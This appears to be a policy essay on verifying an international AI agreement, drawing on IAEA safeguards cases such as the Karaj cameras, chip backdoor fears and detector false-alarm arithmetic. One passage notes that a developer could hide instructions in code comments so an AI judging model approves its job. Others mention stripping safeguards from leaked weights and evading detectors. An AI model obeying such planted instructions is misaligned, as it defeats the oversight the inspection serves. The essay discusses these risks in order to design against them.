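Anyone who obtains a model's leaked weights gains its capabilities. Somebody could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, then train away its safeguards. The developer could not disable the copy, though it would lose much of its commercial value once better models appeared. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would remain dangerous for much longer.

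Inspectors should never hold a copy of the weights, even temporarily. At most, they should have the kind of access the IAEA has to sensitive drawings, which its inspectors study on the state's own premises. They could run their tests at the developer's site or in a neutral data centre and leave with only the results. Code and training data are more like centrifuge drawings than the weights are, because a rival that obtained them would still need the chips and the time to train the model.

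## Can both sides trust the monitoring equipment?

Inspectors who rely on a camera need to be sure that its pictures are genuine, and the host state needs to be sure that the camera does nothing except take pictures. The host could tamper with the camera during the months it spends in the host's building with no inspector present, and the inspectorate could have hidden something inside before bringing it.

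It is hard for the host and the inspector to both trust the equipment. If the host takes a camera apart to look for a transmitter, the inspector will wonder whether the host altered it. If the inspector then takes it away for a final check, the host will wonder the same about the inspector.

Both fears have some basis. American intelligence reportedly hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the UN's cameras in Iraq. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how an owner might deceive an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could also stage a remote video inspection or use AI to generate a false feed. They suggest, among other things, that the auditor direct the camera during the call, which should make a prepared video harder to use.

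### How the IAEA protects its equipment

The IAEA's traditional seal is a pair of small metal cups that snap together over the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph random marks inside the cups before the seal is used, then check the marks against the photographs when an inspector brings it back to Vienna. Anyone who broke the seal and replaced it would have to copy those marks. A newer kind of seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time whenever somebody opens the loop.

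Seals are less secure than they look. In the 1990s a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested 94 types of seal, most of them in common use, and found cheap, simple ways to defeat them all. The IAEA therefore asks outside specialists to attack its equipment before using it. It keeps the results confidential because they would help a cheat, so the host cannot read them either.

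Modern IAEA cameras sign each picture with a short code calculated from the picture and a secret key, and the inspector checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single pixel, the check fails. The key is stored in a tamper-indicating case, and opening the case erases the key, so an intruder cannot use it to sign false pictures. The signature proves only that this camera took the picture. It would still be valid if somebody had put a photograph of an empty room in front of the lens, so inspectors also need seals, visits and sometimes a second camera.

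The IAEA shares much of its equipment with Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, and with ABACC, the inspectorate for Brazil and Argentina. Sharing saves money and means fewer devices in the plant. It also means that a body the host helps to run understands well what the equipment does. But the IAEA has to draw its own conclusions, so it must be able to authenticate the data itself and cannot simply accept a copy from its partner.

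The IAEA builds little of its monitoring equipment itself. It buys from commercial suppliers and relies on about twenty governments that pay for research through voluntary support programmes. Russia and China have such programmes, but the American one, which dates from 1977, is by far the largest. American government laboratories helped to develop the monitor that measured enrichment at Natanz under the 2015 nuclear deal. An instrument designed partly by Iran's main adversary was therefore attached to the pipes of Iran's most sensitive plant. That gave Iran a good reason to want to look inside the monitor, though it is not evidence of a hidden function.

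### The cameras at Karaj

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in the nuclear deal. It let the IAEA's cameras keep recording, but the recordings stayed under seal in Iran, and the IAEA would receive them only if the deal came back into force. Four of the cameras were in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge.

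On 23 June 2021 somebody attacked the workshop, reportedly with a drone, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast*. Iran blamed Israel and removed the cameras. The IAEA asked to see them in July and again in August, and Iran showed them to inspectors on 4 September. One camera was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without viewing the contents. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

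Eight days later Grossi and the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service their equipment and replace the storage media. The IAEA reported that Iran let them do so everywhere except at the Karaj workshop, where it turned them away on 26 September. Iran said that the agreement had never covered Karaj. Its ambassador complained that the IAEA had not condemned three acts of sabotage that had occurred within a year, and said that Iran's decisions about the cameras were political and gave the agency no entitlement (Gharibabadi (2021), in *Ambassador Gharibabadi's comments on the IAEA DG Sep 26 report on cameras*).

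In October Iran wrote that its authorities were "investigating whether the terrorists have used the Agency cameras" to launch the attack. It asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that investigators could examine them. Grossi categorically rejected the suspicion. The IAEA explained that the cameras were commercially available models, which it had checked on delivery and kept under its control since. Grossi did not waive the immunity, but he offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present.

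In December Grossi called the idea that the cameras had played a part in sabotage "absurd" and said that nobody could tamper with them (Masterson, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, 2022). He also said that they could not transmit data remotely once installed (Israel Hayom, *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site*, 2021).

Grossi was probably right, since a camera that cannot transmit would not help someone steer a drone, and an attacker could have found the workshop without it. But Iran could not check his reasons, because the IAEA, not Iran, had examined the cameras on delivery. An intelligence agency can also buy a commercially available camera and study how to alter it. No engineer would promise that a camera is tamper-proof, and a tamper-indicating case is meant only to reveal tampering.

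On 15 December, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the IAEA would give Iran's security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyse in front of inspectors, and would install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. Iran said this met its three conditions, which were an investigation, IAEA condemnation of the sabotage, and an inspection of the cameras before installation. Grossi told Iran International that other countries also routinely check cameras before installation.

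Iran could learn from the sample what that model of camera contained, but not what had been inside the four cameras at Karaj in June. The two intact ones would have been much better evidence of that.

Nobody has explained the missing recording to the IAEA's satisfaction. An Iranian official said the storage device had been destroyed in the attack, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. Grossi doubted this and called the disappearance "very strange". An explosion can destroy a memory unit, but inspectors found no fragments of it. Iran had also held the camera remains for more than two months before showing them to anyone, so an outsider cannot tell an accident from concealment.

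According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Masterson, Iran had meanwhile restarted the workshop in August and made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November. The IAEA installed the new cameras in late December, six months after the attack, and used them at Karaj for only about a month. In January Iran moved production to a new workshop in Esfahan. The IAEA sealed the old machines and then installed cameras in the new workshop.

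Iran apparently gained about four months of unrecorded production, whether or not it believed its suspicion. An AI agreement should therefore require a host to stop the monitored work while it disputes the equipment. The stop would have to be short, perhaps a few days until inspectors could install a spare. Otherwise, a third country could keep a data centre shut by blowing up its sensors.

### The removal of 27 cameras

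The larger gap in the record came from Iran's response to a Board resolution, not from doubts about equipment. The resolution, passed on 8 June 2022, criticised Iran over the uranium particles at undeclared sites. Iran then had 27 cameras disconnected, as the Arms Control Association describes. The enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant were also to be removed.

The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted much longer. The Jewish Press (2022) reported that Grossi said in September 2022 that even if Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would first have to establish whether the recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 were complete and accurate. The IAEA had not seen any of those fifteen months of recordings, and it had no recordings of the period that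 followed. It later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges. Signed data would have helped inspectors authenticate the existing recordings, but could not have made up for the missing ones.

Even a three- or four-week interruption in monitoring, which the IAEA thought it could make up for, would be too long for AI. Ten thousand H100 chips need about 29 days to reach the European threshold, so a developer could do most of a large training run in that time.

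### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way to enter or control a device. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

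Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that building them in would help hackers. Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20. China also had a commercial motive for raising doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Still, the regulator had reason to ask. Bill Foster, an American congressman and former physicist, had said that spring that he wanted chips to be trackable and unable to start up without a proper export licence. In August Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, so the report did not contradict Nvidia, but that distinction probably would not have reassured a Chinese buyer much.

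Congress has since moved closer to requiring location checks. The House committee voted 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip. By early autumn the Senate had a companion version in its annual defence bill, Mondaq reports, and supporters were campaigning to keep it in the final text.

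The location check can be harmless, since a chip only has to answer a message quickly. But a foreign owner would have to run software that American law required and an American company wrote. If the bill passes, Nvidia will find it harder to persuade Chinese customers that its chips do only what their owners want.

### Why the host's fear is harder to answer for chips

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. If Iran had refused any camera from a Western supplier, the IAEA could have commissioned one elsewhere, at some cost and delay. China cannot turn to a third country for a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100. Huawei makes a Chinese alternative, but its chips have lagged behind Nvidia's best.

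A host can disconnect a monitoring camera and keep its nuclear plant running, as Iran did. But a data centre cannot operate without its chips, so a host that distrusts them has to accept the risk or give up the computation. The host cannot easily check the chips either, because Nvidia keeps its designs secret and fully examining a chip would destroy it. The designer can also change a chip's behaviour by updating its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, so even a perfect examination would be valid only until the next update.

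If the host made the chips, inspectors would have little reason to trust them, as with American inspectors reading reports from a Huawei processor in a Chinese data centre. An owner might also be able to falsify an American chip's reports. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations, memory use and data traffic, but its designers meant these counters for finding faults, and they are accessible through the firmware. He considers them the weakest basis for metering a hostile owner's chip use. An agreement between rivals should therefore not rely on the chips' own reports.

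### One to install, the others to take apart

Random selection lets the host examine equipment without touching the unit that the inspectors will rely on. Suppose inspectors bring ten identical cameras. The host draws one by lot for the inspectors to use, they seal it at once, and the host takes the other nine apart. If the host's engineers can recognise a transmitter, they have a 90% chance of finding it when one camera contains one, and they are certain to find at least one when two cameras do. Nobody uses the nine again, so tampering with them would not affect the monitoring.

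Taking apart a random sample of the equipment is cheap for cameras but less so for AI chips. A buyer of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each could take apart 299 of them for about $9 million. If 1% of the chips had a hidden function, the buyer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten chips had it, the chance would be about 3%. Random selection is a better defence against sabotage than against espionage, because a remote shutdown has to affect a large share of the chips to do much damage, while a spy might need only a few.

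Laboratory examination can also miss tampering. In 2013 computer scientists showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without changing the wiring. Others soon found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but searching 80 billion transistors for them would be a huge task.

### Joint design and old processors

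Two governments can also design a device together, as Britain and Norway did from 2007 with an information barrier for checking warheads. Each side could then reject any part whose purpose the other could not explain. Joint design should expose a suspicious function in the plans, but it cannot show that a factory followed the plans, so it works best with random selection.

Rivals are unlikely to design a leading AI chip together, because the better designer would give away its technology. They could, however, jointly design the small processor that supervises a chip from outside. Ansari mentions two published designs for such security hardware, OpenTitan and Caliptra, which specialists in any country can search for flaws. A public design gives both sides the same knowledge, but they still have to check the finished part.

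Both sides can trust equipment more easily when its parts are simple. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a prototype warhead detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor that ran early home computers. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for an engineer to compare each one with the design under a microscope. The detector could also use chips made decades ago, before any manufacturer could have known they would be used to inspect warheads.

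The 6502, an old processor, executes roughly half a million instructions a second. To record the traffic on a single data-centre cable carrying 100 billion bits a second, it would have to process about 25,000 bytes with each instruction, which is impossible. An old processor could run a seal, a clock or an electricity meter, but recording cluster traffic requires modern hardware, which is much harder to check.

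### Sensors outside the chip

An electricity meter on the supply cable works even if the chip's reports are false or the host's software is not genuine. The host can put its own meter on the same cable and compare the readings. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 150 kilowatts. A host that claimed its data centre was idle could not easily hide that load from a meter on the centre's only power supply.

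An inspector cannot tell from the meter what the chips are computing. A climate simulation may draw power much like a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. A very precise meter also poses a risk to the host, because rapid changes in power use can reveal details of a computation, including secret keys. Averaging the readings over a minute or more would remove most of that risk, but also some of the detail that helps an inspector recognise training.

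For a first agreement between the United States and China, such meters would still be a better choice than functions inside the chips. Both countries can build them, and either can afford to take apart nine for every one it installs. The meters could reveal a large run in a data centre whose owner claimed it was idle. If the owner said instead that the data centre was busy forecasting the weather, inspectors would need other evidence to check the claim.

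## Can an algorithm's output support an accusation?

Inspectors who monitored thousands of computing jobs through meters and logs could not read every record, so they would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. The software would probably use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to classify things. The IAEA already uses such software. In 2025 critics claimed that an algorithm had produced the IAEA's case against Iran. The claim confused two different things, but the Agency still found it hard to refute.

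### What machine learning does in safeguards

IAEA cameras take far more pictures than inspectors can study, and most show nothing of interest. Software trained on labelled pictures can find the ones that matter, such as those showing somebody moving a container of used fuel. By June 2025 the Agency had authorised such software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

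The IAEA also searches scientific papers, news, trade records and other public material for signs of undeclared nuclear work. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale et al., 2024) describes a program that constantly collects web pages for analysts to review and tag. The IAEA had tested additions that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of nuclear production. In 2025 the IAEA reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process this material, with an analyst validating what the software finds. It had also introduced a chatbot, run on its own computers, mainly for administrative work.

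Other tools are still at the research stage. *AI/ML applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Evans, 2024) presents work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on flagging anomalies across several kinds of data at once. The slides also describe a prototype assistant that helps inspectors check seals. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that lets a reviewer search surveillance pictures by typing a description. The team demonstrated it during a training exercise. *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala) points to persistent gaps in moving such technologies beyond the pilot stage.

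The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, developed software for Euratom that inspectors already use. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) says the software can cut the events that inspectors review by hand from 700 in six months to 11, "while still spotting everything that matters". *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software trains a separate model for each camera, because facilities differ and labelled pictures are scarce.

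This would save a lot of work, but the Joint Research Centre does not say how many of the 700 events were relevant, and it gives no rate of misses or false alarms. Even if all 11 were relevant and the software missed none, that would be too few events to be 95% confident that it catches more than about three in four relevant events.

People make the final judgement with all the tools in use. The IAEA workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) concludes that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

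### Two things called Mosaic

The best-known claim to the contrary appeared within two weeks of the Board's resolution against Iran. The Ron Paul Institute's *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025), reprinted from the Strategic Culture Foundation, says the case against Iran came from "Palantir's Mosaic platform". Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose customers include armies and police forces. The article relies for its details on DD Geo-politics, a commentary outlet that it quotes at length.

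Several of those details come from Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018). Citing officials and IAEA documents, Bloomberg reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the IAEA. The software mapped the links between people, places and nuclear material, and it was "at the analytical core" of the Agency's new $50 million Mosaic platform.

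That platform was much larger than Palantir's tool. The IAEA (2018) described MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) as a three-year, €41 million (about $50 million) project in which 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 applications, including ones that process states' declarations and store inspection records. The Agency's announcement does not mention Palantir. Abazi and Coyne (2018), both IAEA employees, write in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that the project replaced a mainframe system about 20 years old.

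Later accounts gave Palantir's tool the name and price of the whole project. MintPress News was already calling the software itself Mosaic in May 2018. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) says the IAEA contracted Palantir to carry out the $50 million modernisation. The version of June 2025 changed more than the name:

| Claim in June 2025 | What the earlier record supports |
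|---|---|
| Mosaic is Palantir's $50 million AI system | Bloomberg reported that Palantir's tool was part of the IAEA's $50 million platform |
| It helped cast suspicion on more than 60 Iranian sites | Bloomberg counted 60 unscheduled inspections, which is not the same as 60 sites |
| It was first meant to find insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan | American forces did use Palantir's software there, but the IAEA developed MOSAIC for safeguards |
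| Its data shaped the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025 | Nothing, since Bloomberg's article is seven years older than the report |

In a longer version that July, Klarenberg quotes an IAEA document describing MOSAIC as more than 20 software projects, but he still calls it a tool created by Palantir. One of the projects he lists, the Collaborative Analysis Platform, combines information from many sources, so it would be a natural place for software like Palantir's.

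Palantir's software may well have helped inspectors decide where to look in Iran. Bloomberg reported that it helped them plan and justify unscheduled visits. But the Board based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material, which inspectors had detected in their own samples. No published evidence shows that an algorithm's output was part of that finding.

The claim has continued to change. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) says that MOSAIC flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025, and that this was reportedly the basis of Israel's intelligence. A flag raised in June could not have shaped a report dated 31 May. Inspectors were also still measuring Iran's declared uranium themselves, so they did not need to infer how much there was.

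Grossi responded at the United Nations in late October 2025, around the time he presented the IAEA's annual report to the General Assembly. UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) covers the presentation. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the exchange, reports that he denied that the Agency blindly follows the conclusions of some mysterious AI platform and said that AI helps sort information while inspectors draw the conclusions. His exact words remain unverified. This account agrees with what the IAEA has published about its tools, but it doesn't establish whether the Agency still uses Palantir's software or for what.

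The IAEA could not deny the whole claim, because part of it was probably true. In 2018 Palantir declined to comment, and an IAEA spokesman told Bloomberg only that the Agency's data-mining took place in "a secure environment" and within its "existing legal framework". To prove that software had not singled out a particular site, the Agency would have had to reveal what had singled it out, which might expose information that governments had supplied in confidence. Anyone who already distrusted the IAEA could take its silence as confirmation.

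The worry was also reasonable. Andreas Persbo, who then ran Vertic, a London organisation that advises governments on verification, told Bloomberg that a false assumption in such a system produces false results unless someone qualifies it properly, and that "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real". In the same article, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, warned that a little false information in the archive Israel had stolen could cause a flurry of unnecessary inspections.

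### A thousand alarms for ten violations

Even with perfectly genuine data, a good detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an AI inspectorate monitors 100,000 computing jobs, 10 of which violate the agreement. Its software catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
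| Violations | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| All jobs | 1,009.4 | 98,990.6 | 100,000 |

The software raises about 1,009 alarms, of which about 10 are real. The chance that a flagged job is a violation is therefore

9.5 / 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%,

or about one in 106. An official who heard that the detector was "95% accurate" might easily take an alarm to mean that the accused was 95% likely to be guilty. The alarms are mostly false because honest jobs outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one, so even 1% of them is a large number.

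The number of alarms would not identify a cheating country either. A country that ran 100,000 jobs, all honest, would have about 1,000 alarms, and it would have about 1,009 if 10 of those jobs were violations. Either total would typically vary by about 30 by chance.

An alarm is still useful. Before it, a given job had one chance in 10,000 of being a violation, and afterwards it has about one in 106. That is a good reason to ask the operator what the job was. If each answer took an inspector two hours to check, all the alarms would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A thousand wrongful accusations would do much more harm, and a government that expected them would not sign. (An agreement that let alarms trigger inspections automatically would have to allow for the same arithmetic.)

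A much lower rate of false alarms would help. If the software wrongly flagged only one honest job in 10,000, about half its alarms would be real. For 95% of alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one honest job in 200,000. To show with 95% confidence that it met that limit, engineers would have to run it on about 600,000 jobs they knew to be honest and get no false alarms.

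The inspectorate could also apply a second test to the flagged jobs. If this test were equally good and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 9 violations and 10 honest jobs would fail both. A third such test would leave 8.6 violations and 0.1 honest jobs, so nearly 99% of the remaining alarms would be real. But errors are often related, and three detectors that rely on power readings will probably all flag the same climate simulation.

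When Euratom's software flags an event in surveillance pictures, inspectors can look at the pictures and see whether anyone moved a container. Checking a flagged computing job would be harder, because inspectors may have only an unusual pattern of electricity use to look at. They would need other evidence, such as the job's logs or a re-run of part of the computation.

### Why AI workloads are harder to classify

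The example assumes that the inspectorate knows its detector's error rates. For AI workloads, these would be difficult to measure.

There is no AI treaty, so nobody has a collection of real violations of one. Nuclear researchers have a milder version of this problem, because public pictures of objects such as containers for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, are rare. Sandia's researchers therefore generated pictures by computer. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* presents their collection, called Limbo, which includes both real and generated pictures of these containers.

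Engineers could similarly stage forbidden training runs. A detector would have to catch 59 of them in a row before an observer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of runs like those. But a government that wants to cheat will look for a method the engineers did not think of. And if all the staged runs took place on one cluster, the detector may have learned to recognise the cluster rather than the forbidden training. Testers should therefore use runs that the detector's developers have never seen.

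Measured error rates can also go out of date when software changes. A camera above a storage pond may record much the same scene for years, while a data centre can adopt a new training method next month. Reinforcement learning has already made much of training look like ordinary use of a model. Suppose the inspectorate screens 100,000 honest jobs, and an update to a popular program raises the share that look suspicious from 1% to 2%. It would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, though nobody had changed their behaviour. The inspectorate would have to measure the error rates again after every important update and treat older figures with caution.

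Some proposals would also use AI models to judge AI developers' work. Dean and Larsen, for example, would use AI to help sort a company's computing jobs by whether they make AI more capable. A language model could read far more code than a human auditor, but the IAEA's workshop report calls plausible, completely wrong answers "an inevitable feature" of current generative AI. The developer also writes much of what the judging model reads, and could use code comments to describe capability research as safety research or to hide instructions for the model to approve the job.

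Using two judging models would help less than it seems to, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. China and the United States are also unlikely to accept verdicts from each other's models, especially if the model's developer competes with the company under examination.

### What an accused state should be able to test

Suppose a state declares that 5,000 chips ran weather forecasts throughout March, but a detector using power and network readings classifies the job as training. If the inspectorate wants to go beyond asking the state about the discrepancy, the state should be able to test every step from the readings to the accusation.

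The accused state should first receive the data. Governments had some reason to withhold the originals of the laptop documents from Iran, since releasing them could have exposed an informant, but readings from the state's own building carry no such risk. The state can compare the readings with those from its own meters, and digital signatures would show whether anyone had altered the data.

The state also needs to know the detection method, which is harder to arrange. If it received a copy of the detector, it could practise disguising jobs until they passed. The inspectorate could instead let the state's experts test the detector a limited number of times, on jobs of their choice, in a neutral data centre, and then replace it. A cryptographic hash of the detector, given to the state in advance, would prove that the version tested was the one that raised the alarm. This would be too expensive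 to do for a thousand alarms, but only the few that remained unexplained after questioning would need it.

A detector's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of work. If 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs were weather forecasts and the detector wrongly flagged 300 of them, its overall rate of false alarms could still be 1%. The accused state should therefore get the error rates for jobs like its own, run on similar chips with current software, and the number of tests used to measure them.

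Finally, someone independent should repeat the analysis. The IAEA's network of 26 outside laboratories is a model for this. They analyse samples in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and at the European Commission. The IAEA says it regularly compares the laboratories' results to check their quality. Several countries could likewise run the detector on the same readings, which would expose a mistake or tampering by the inspectorate. But if the detector misclassifies weather forecasting as training, every country that runs it will get the same wrong result.

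The best independent test would be for a neutral data centre to re-run a few randomly chosen parts of the forecast, without using the detector. If the results matched the declaration, the inspectorate should withdraw its question about the job. If they did not, it would have evidence for a finding without relying on a statistical pattern. A refusal to hand over the files could itself support a finding, as North Korea's refusal of access did.

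An inspectorate could check each draft finding by deleting every reference to the algorithm and asking whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. The 2025 finding against Iran passes because the uranium particles and Iran's answers about them still support it. A finding that a job was "probably training" because a classifier gave it a high score would fail.

Governments also need to know what software an inspectorate uses. The IAEA could have answered the Mosaic claim more easily in June 2025 if it had already published a list of its analysis programs, their suppliers, and the decisions each program may influence. An AI inspectorate should publish such a list before it questions anyone about an alarm, because the list would be much less convincing if it first appeared in reply to an accusation. It need not reveal how a detector works.

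## Who may accuse, on whose evidence, and who decides?

Someone has to decide whether inspectors' evidence amounts to a breach, even when that evidence does not depend on an algorithm. For nuclear material, the IAEA's Board decides, and it can report a state to the Security Council without proof that anyone has built or tried to build a weapon.

### What the Board has to establish

Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, the Board can act if the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Diversion means using material for a purpose the agreement forbids, whether or not the state had declared it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, uses the negotiating record to explain why the rule is worded this way. The drafters thought inspectors were unlikely ever to prove diversion, so a rule requiring proof would have been useless. They also covered diversion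 for "purposes unknown", so that inspectors need not show what missing material was for.

Suppose a state cannot account for ten kilograms of plutonium and says it went out with the waste. The inspectors have no evidence of a bomb but cannot confirm the state's explanation. The Board may report the state, but it must first consider how much assurance the inspections have given and offer the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide more. The drafters wanted this step to protect states from accusations over trivial matters, but a state that ignores the opportunity also gives the Board a further reason to act.

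Carlson regards a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. A state may restrict access for a limited time on safety grounds, but it must promptly agree with the Agency on another way to do the checks. No state had used this provision by 2022. It seems to suit a bombed enrichment plant, if the state really offered inspectors an alternative.

A state that disputes a paragraph 19 finding cannot take it to a neutral tribunal. The model agreement sends most other disputes to three arbitrators but expressly excludes these. Iran called its September 2026 referral to the Security Council baseless, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, but it could not ask a tribunal to rule on that claim.

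### How sure, and how soon

The model agreement sets no standard of proof. Carlson applies the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, under which diversion must be more likely than not. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reviewed the first five states the Board reported. He found that members had accepted evidence, or even grounds for suspicion, as enough. A Board that thought diversion 40% likely could report the case on suspicion but not on the balance of probabilities.

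Governments have not agreed on what counts as a breach either. The IAEA's 2022 glossary, which has no legal force, defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, as Alvira notes. Read literally, that covers late paperwork. According to an annual IAEA report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, Brazil had sent more than 180 accounting reports over forty days late, or 18% of those it owed. Thailand had sent only 16 late, but that was 81% of its total. Carlson would reserve the term "non-compliance" for a violation that defeats the purpose of the agreement.

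In 2009 an international commission on disarmament urged the IAEA to apply technical criteria consistently and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. Jenkins replied that a precise definition of non-compliance would be risky, because members could refuse to report a dangerous case on the grounds that it fell outside the wording, and governments would lose room for diplomacy. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) similarly concludes that the process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic". Jenkins and Findlay are probably right about the definition, but members could be given a deadline and still decide as they liked.

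New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the Statute makes reporting non-compliance mandatory, but the Statute sets no deadline. The Board usually reports a state within days of the finding. In Iran's case, it waited 22 months after a damning report in November 2003 before making a finding, and a little over four more months before reporting it. The first delay had a benefit, because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. After the June 2025 finding, the Board took another 15 months to report Iran, which required a separate resolution, according to Reuters. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could complete 15 consecutive training runs at the European threshold.

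### South Korea, 2004

In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out undeclared nuclear experiments. They had enriched uranium with lasers, made uranium metal, and dissolved irradiated fuel to separate plutonium. The experiments produced only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. But some of the uranium was enriched to 77%, and the inspectors reported that some officials had at first acted in ways that could look like concealment.

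The Board made no finding of non-compliance. Its chairman recorded that the failure to report the experiments was "of serious concern" and encouraged South Korea to keep cooperating.

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) thinks politics was at least part of the reason. He had run the IAEA's safeguards department, so he knew the case well. South Korea is an American ally, and the Agency's report on it used milder language than its reports on Iran and Libya, which it described as "in breach" of their obligations. Iran later cited the inconsistency in its own defence.

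Jenkins and Carlson give a more innocent explanation. South Korea's government said it had not known about the experiments, which had already stopped, and inspectors found no sign that it wanted a weapons capability. Carlson blames poor training and a regulator that lacked independence.

Other cases help to test these explanations:

| Case | What the state had hidden | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
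| Romania, 1992 | Separation of about 0.1 grams of plutonium under the communist government | Reported it to the Security Council for information only |
| Libya, 2004 | More than ten years of work on enrichment, and weapon designs | Found non-compliance and reported it for information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small experiments with enrichment and plutonium | Made no finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium, small irradiation experiments, and design information | Made no finding |

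The lack of any sign of weapons intent is a better explanation than small scale or cooperation for why the Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Scale and cooperation cannot fully explain the decision, because the Board did find Romania and Libya in non-compliance. Romania had separated even less plutonium and its new government had volunteered the information, while Libya was giving up its whole programme. The lack of weapons intent also fits the Board's decision not to make a finding against Egypt, which had no American alliance like South Korea's. Still, the Board could have found South Korea in non-compliance and reported it for information, as it had done with Libya eight months earlier. Libya suffered no penalty for that, and the United States soon eased its sanctions on the country. Even Jenkins, who defends the Board's record, says a formal finding would have been helpful.

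Nobody can settle how much the alliance mattered, because the Board doesn't explain its decisions. An AI agreement should require members to give reasons when they vote. Governments could still give insincere reasons, but they would find it harder to ignore the reasons they gave in an ally's case when a rival did the same thing.

### Judging a state as a whole

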